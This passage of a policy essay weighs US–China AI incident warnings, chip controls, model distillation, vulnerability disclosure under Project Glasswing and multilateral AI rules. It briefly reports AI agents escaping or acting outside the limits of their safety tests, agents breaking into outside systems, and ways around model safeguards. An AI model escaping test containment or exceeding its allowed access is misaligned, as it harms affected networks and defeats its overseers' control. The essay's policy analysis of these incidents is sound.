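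A warning can also reveal sensitive information. If Washington tells Beijing how an American company's agents got out, Chinese intelligence officers learn about a weakness in that company's defences, and they may learn which American networks the agents damaged. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to report the danger to each other first and the technical cause later, after the company has fixed the weakness.

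Talking is therefore worthwhile as long as nobody expects much from it. The channel takes few resources, and avoiding even one false accusation would justify it. But so far the September agreement only gives the two governments a place where they could later decide to act on criminals and terrorists.

### Chips and copied models

The two governments have kept some of their worst disputes out of the dialogue. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the negotiators left US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China out of the talks on 20 September. This probably made the incident channel easier to agree on, but the dispute over chips continued.

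On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the American commerce department tightened the restrictions. The new rule also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

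The commerce department issued the rule, but the treasury department and the National Security Council wrote it, Mint reports in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So the treasury department, whose head is offering Beijing warnings about AI accidents, also helped cut off Chinese companies' access to chips. From Washington's side these policies are compatible, since one concerns accidents and the other competition, but a Chinese official might find them harder to separate. Li Yan writes that responsible countries should not use core technology to pressure others, or block the AI supply chain in the name of national security.

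The chip controls have little direct effect on criminals, who need far fewer chips than a company training a leading model. The controls may affect them indirectly by slowing the Chinese developers whose open-weight models they download. The rule on rented computers could also help, because a data centre that has to check whether a customer is Chinese may learn more about its other customers too. But that isn't the rule's purpose, and Beijing is unlikely to see the rule as a contribution to shared security.

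American companies also accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models, which means training new models on the originals' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. Its complaint was partly about safety, because a distilled model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

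If Anthropic is right, distillation affects what non-state actors can do as well as companies' profits. A Chinese company might copy some of a closed American model's abilities and publish the resulting model. A criminal could then download abilities that the American company had tried to limit to account holders. Stopping distillation would lengthen the open-weight lag. It would also protect American companies from cheaper competitors, so Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that the talk of safety is partly about money. China's draft export rules, which would protect some of its own companies' technology, suggest that Beijing may come to share the American concern.

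The two governments could also bring this dispute into the incident channel. On a literal reading, an operation that collects millions of answers from Claude is a serious incident involving an American model. Washington might be tempted to report it through the channel, and Beijing might then use the channel to protest about chips. Both governments would do better to keep these complaints in the trade talks, because officials who expect another accusation may be slow to answer a real warning.

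### Blaming the model's country

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that foreign AI models were multiplying and that most of them were Chinese. He added that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models, and they are dangerous".

Part of this is well founded. Hackers do use DeepSeek's models, and the best Chinese open-weight models can carry out some serious attacks. But American models have been involved in attacks too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, an American model, against about 30 organisations.

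Bessent's wording makes it easier to mistakenly blame Beijing for every attack carried out with a Chinese model, though he did not accuse it of ordering them all. An American who hears that a "Chinese model" has attacked a hospital may well think of the Chinese government, even if the attacker was a teenager in another country. A terrorist who wanted to set the two states against each other would only have to use a DeepSeek model and leave traces of it. The remark is especially unhelpful because Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and may one day have to ask He Lifeng whether China was responsible for an attack and weigh the answer fairly.

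Bessent thinks the best protection against foreign models is for American companies to keep a substantial lead. He called them "our shield" in the same interview, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). That lead gives defenders a head start, but a hospital with old software can still lose its files to an attacker using a model that is six months behind.

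## Would shared defence or a wider agreement do more?

A hospital that keeps its software updated is safer from all hackers, whatever the United States and China have promised each other. Governments might therefore do better to put less effort into reassurance and more into defence. They could also try to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, or agree on rules with many more countries. Each approach can do things that a promise about national AI programmes can't, but all of them still depend partly on the United States and China.

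### Keeping AI from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue for denying dangerous AI to terrorists. They think great powers can deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

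Governments would start by requiring sellers of advanced AI chips to get a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said they were. A chip could also estimate its own position from signal delays and shut down in a forbidden country. Companies would guard unreleased model weights against terrorists and disloyal staff. They would train models offered online to refuse dangerous requests, and would check customers' identities before relaxing those limits for a virologist, for example. Governments would also agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills.

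The plan does not try to keep American weights from the Chinese government. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that security good enough to stop a superpower could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They also think publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival state. Beijing could accept that part of the plan without accepting weaker AI for itself. But the plan's example of chip smuggling is a shipment diverted from Singapore to China, so Chinese officials may wonder whether the chip controls are aimed at China.

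Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, answered them in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that terrorists with advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but objects that any given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She imagines a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little. An AI capability that first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

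This objection is strong against controls on chips. Tracking chips can limit who trains the next leading model, but GLM-5.3's weights would fit on five accelerators, and no licensing office will find every set of five. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck.

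Denying access to a closed model is much easier, but it can shut out honest users along with criminals. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the American restrictions on Fable and Mythos in June 2026 followed a warning from Amazon about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found the restrictions too complicated to apply and withdrew both models from everyone.

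Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but they concede that denial is not a permanent solution and say it gives governments time to make society more resilient. She also favours limited efforts to delay the spread. Both approaches need Beijing's help to do this, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They differ mainly over whether governments should put most of their effort into delaying the spread or into making society more resilient.

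### What defenders can do in four to seven months

Toner calls the period before a new ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During it, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could teach power and water companies about the coming attacks, plan how to recover from them, stockpile protective equipment and improve the detection of new diseases. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier, arguing that control becomes less feasible as more developers learn to build advanced systems.

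If open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months, defenders in theory have just enough time to find and repair many software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an industry convention under which whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if a fix comes sooner, until about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix, which would put publication about 59 days after discovery. With a four-month lag, or about 120 days, defenders would have to find such a flaw by about day 60, or by day 30 if it needed the full 90 days. With a seven-month lag, those deadlines would move to about day 150 and day 120.

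The two-week average probably understates how long developers take to fix flaws, because Anthropic published it about six weeks after its programme began, when only flaws fixed quickly could be included.

That programme, Project Glasswing, is the best available test of how much defenders can do with a head start. It began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join, from over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. At the time, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. In August one company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 and published its weights. The newest partners had by then had at most three months to prepare.

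Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97 (Openwall, 2026). The number of fixes had reached 421 by early September (Garrity, 2026). On 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 fixes. These counts come from the company's own dashboard.

So when GLM-5.3 came out, the maintainers of this software had fixed at most about 400 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Between May and November they fixed roughly 100 a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November.

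Many of those reports don't describe serious dangers, though. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

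VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts far fewer fixes, at 217. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the figure of 629 covers every fix that maintainers are known to have released. He adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software quietly, so outsiders can't count those repairs. The public figures could therefore make the head start look less useful than it was. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more suspicious after the May update, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, since the details would help attackers, but secrecy also means that people have to trust a company praising its own product.

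VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of only two that attackers had used. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or the repairs may have come in time. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

### Why repairs are slow

AI now finds software flaws faster than people can check and repair them, and some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. One of these maintainers, a university teacher, looks after the time-zone file for Linux-based systems without pay.

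Organisations that repair their own code can move much faster, because they don't have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available.

Money can also help fix other people's code. IBM and its software subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to a project called Lightwell. It fixed more than 400 flaws in widely used Java code between June and October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Lightwell also adapts fixes to older versions of programs, which a hospital with old software needs. But it offers this service to selected business customers, and the early participants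 the magazine names are banks and payment companies.

After maintainers release a fix, somebody still has to install it. Until then, the fix may help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. GLM-5.3-Flash built its $20 exploit from public information about known flaws. A hospital that waits a year to update its systems may be less safe after the fix comes out than before.

Governments could use the time better by paying maintainers and helping hospitals install updates, instead of paying for more searches. This support would be worth providing even if the lag proved shorter than expected.

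A lag of four to seven months is too short to create a new system of biological defences, but it may be long enough to adjust an existing one. A synthetic DNA company that already screens orders for dangerous sequences could probably tighten its checks within weeks. Making rules takes longer. In October 2023 President Biden ordered screening rules that would apply to federally funded buyers. They were due to take effect in April 2025, but in May President Trump ordered officials to revise them. The two orders were 19 months apart, more than twice as long as a seven-month lag. Nobody has established that the lag in biology is the same as in hacking.

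Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders no warning. She suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities before any model has them. In 2025 she thought governments could already foresee models that helped novices create known pathogens, and should have started preparing.

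Adaptation is the alternative that requires the least agreement between the United States and China, because each can protect its own hospitals without asking the other. But a promise to give notice of powerful open-weight models, or to delay their publication, would make those preparations more useful.

CEPS (2026), a European think tank, sees the lag as a head start for defenders but asks who counts as a defender. Anthropic plans to add partners in consultation with the American and allied governments, so a Chinese power company is unlikely to be invited. Lawfare notes that restricted access also delays the benefits of new models and makes developers' claims harder to check.

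### Rules for more than two countries

Zheng Lefeng, in the Brookings collection, wants the United States and China to agree on a few forbidden uses of AI and then promote them through regional bodies and the United Nations. He would not try to deny the technology to everyone, because it is already too widespread and commercial. Qi Haotian would also involve companies, researchers and international organisations. He compares this with public health, where laboratories, governments and private firms warn each other about outbreaks. AI developers, hosting companies and security firms could exchange warnings in the same way without waiting for a treaty, although some are competitors and may prefer to keep embarrassing incidents quiet.

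Adding more countries to an agreement would do little to control leading developers, since nearly all are American or Chinese. It would do more to control the machines that run downloaded models, because police in the country where a criminal rents them may be the only people who can identify him. Qi points out that many developing countries are especially exposed to cybercrime and lack the means to respond. Training and equipment might therefore help them more than another set of rules.

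In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that could take up the subject, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel can describe the danger from open-weight models but not prescribe a policy, and neither body can stop a release. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. A month earlier, Zheng was still urging the two governments to bring non-state actors into their discussions.

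National AI safety institutes have done more practical work on open-weight models. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, for example, but no Chinese institute shared responsibility for the findings. China was also not among the ten founding members of the international network that such institutes formed in November 2024. A joint test by Chinese and American experts would be harder for either government to dismiss as propaganda.

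Binding global rules look unlikely for now. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". He seems to object to worldwide rules, not to every agreement with China. Even so, the United States could veto an AI version of Resolution 1540 in the Security Council, and a wider treaty without the United States or China would leave out most of the companies that matter.

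### Does helping a rival defend itself reassure it?

A government that tells its rival about a software flaw gives up a chance to attack through it. A state planning such an attack would lose more by disclosing the flaw than a peaceful state would, so by Kydd's test disclosure is better evidence of good intentions than a friendly speech. Disclosure also makes the rival safer, even if the rival learns nothing about the government's motives.

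The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rival can't see what the sender has kept back. If Washington knew of 100 flaws in the software that Chinese power stations use, it could report 90 and keep the ten best for its own hackers. Governments already do something close to this. The American government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to report to software makers and which to keep. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products within two days, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese spies use some of these flaws. Each side therefore has reason to fear that the other would use a private warning to attack people who had not yet installed the fix.

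Sharing is less risky when the fix goes to everyone. The flaws that Anthropic has published include several in Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, which organisations in both China and the United States use. A Chinese bank can install the fixes on the same day as an American one, without any agreement between the two governments. But this does little to reassure Beijing about the American government, because a private company did the work.

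Kyle Chan suggests that the two countries exchange information about people who try to misuse AI, including what they asked a model, what it answered and who they might be. This could expose a gang that switches between American and Chinese models. But it could also warn hackers who secretly work for the government receiving the information, as the QTFY contractors allegedly did for Chinese state clients. The two sides could begin by sharing methods of attack without names, though that would make it harder to catch anyone.

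Exchanging test methods has a similar drawback. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to do well on them. Comparing how the tests work while keeping the most sensitive questions private would be safer.

The least risky thing to share may be advice on keeping AI agents under control during tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of their safety tests, so American and Chinese companies have both had this problem. An American engineer who explained how an agent got out could help a Chinese company prevent the same accident. The explanation would give a hacker very little to use against a hospital, as long as the engineer's company had already closed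 the gap.
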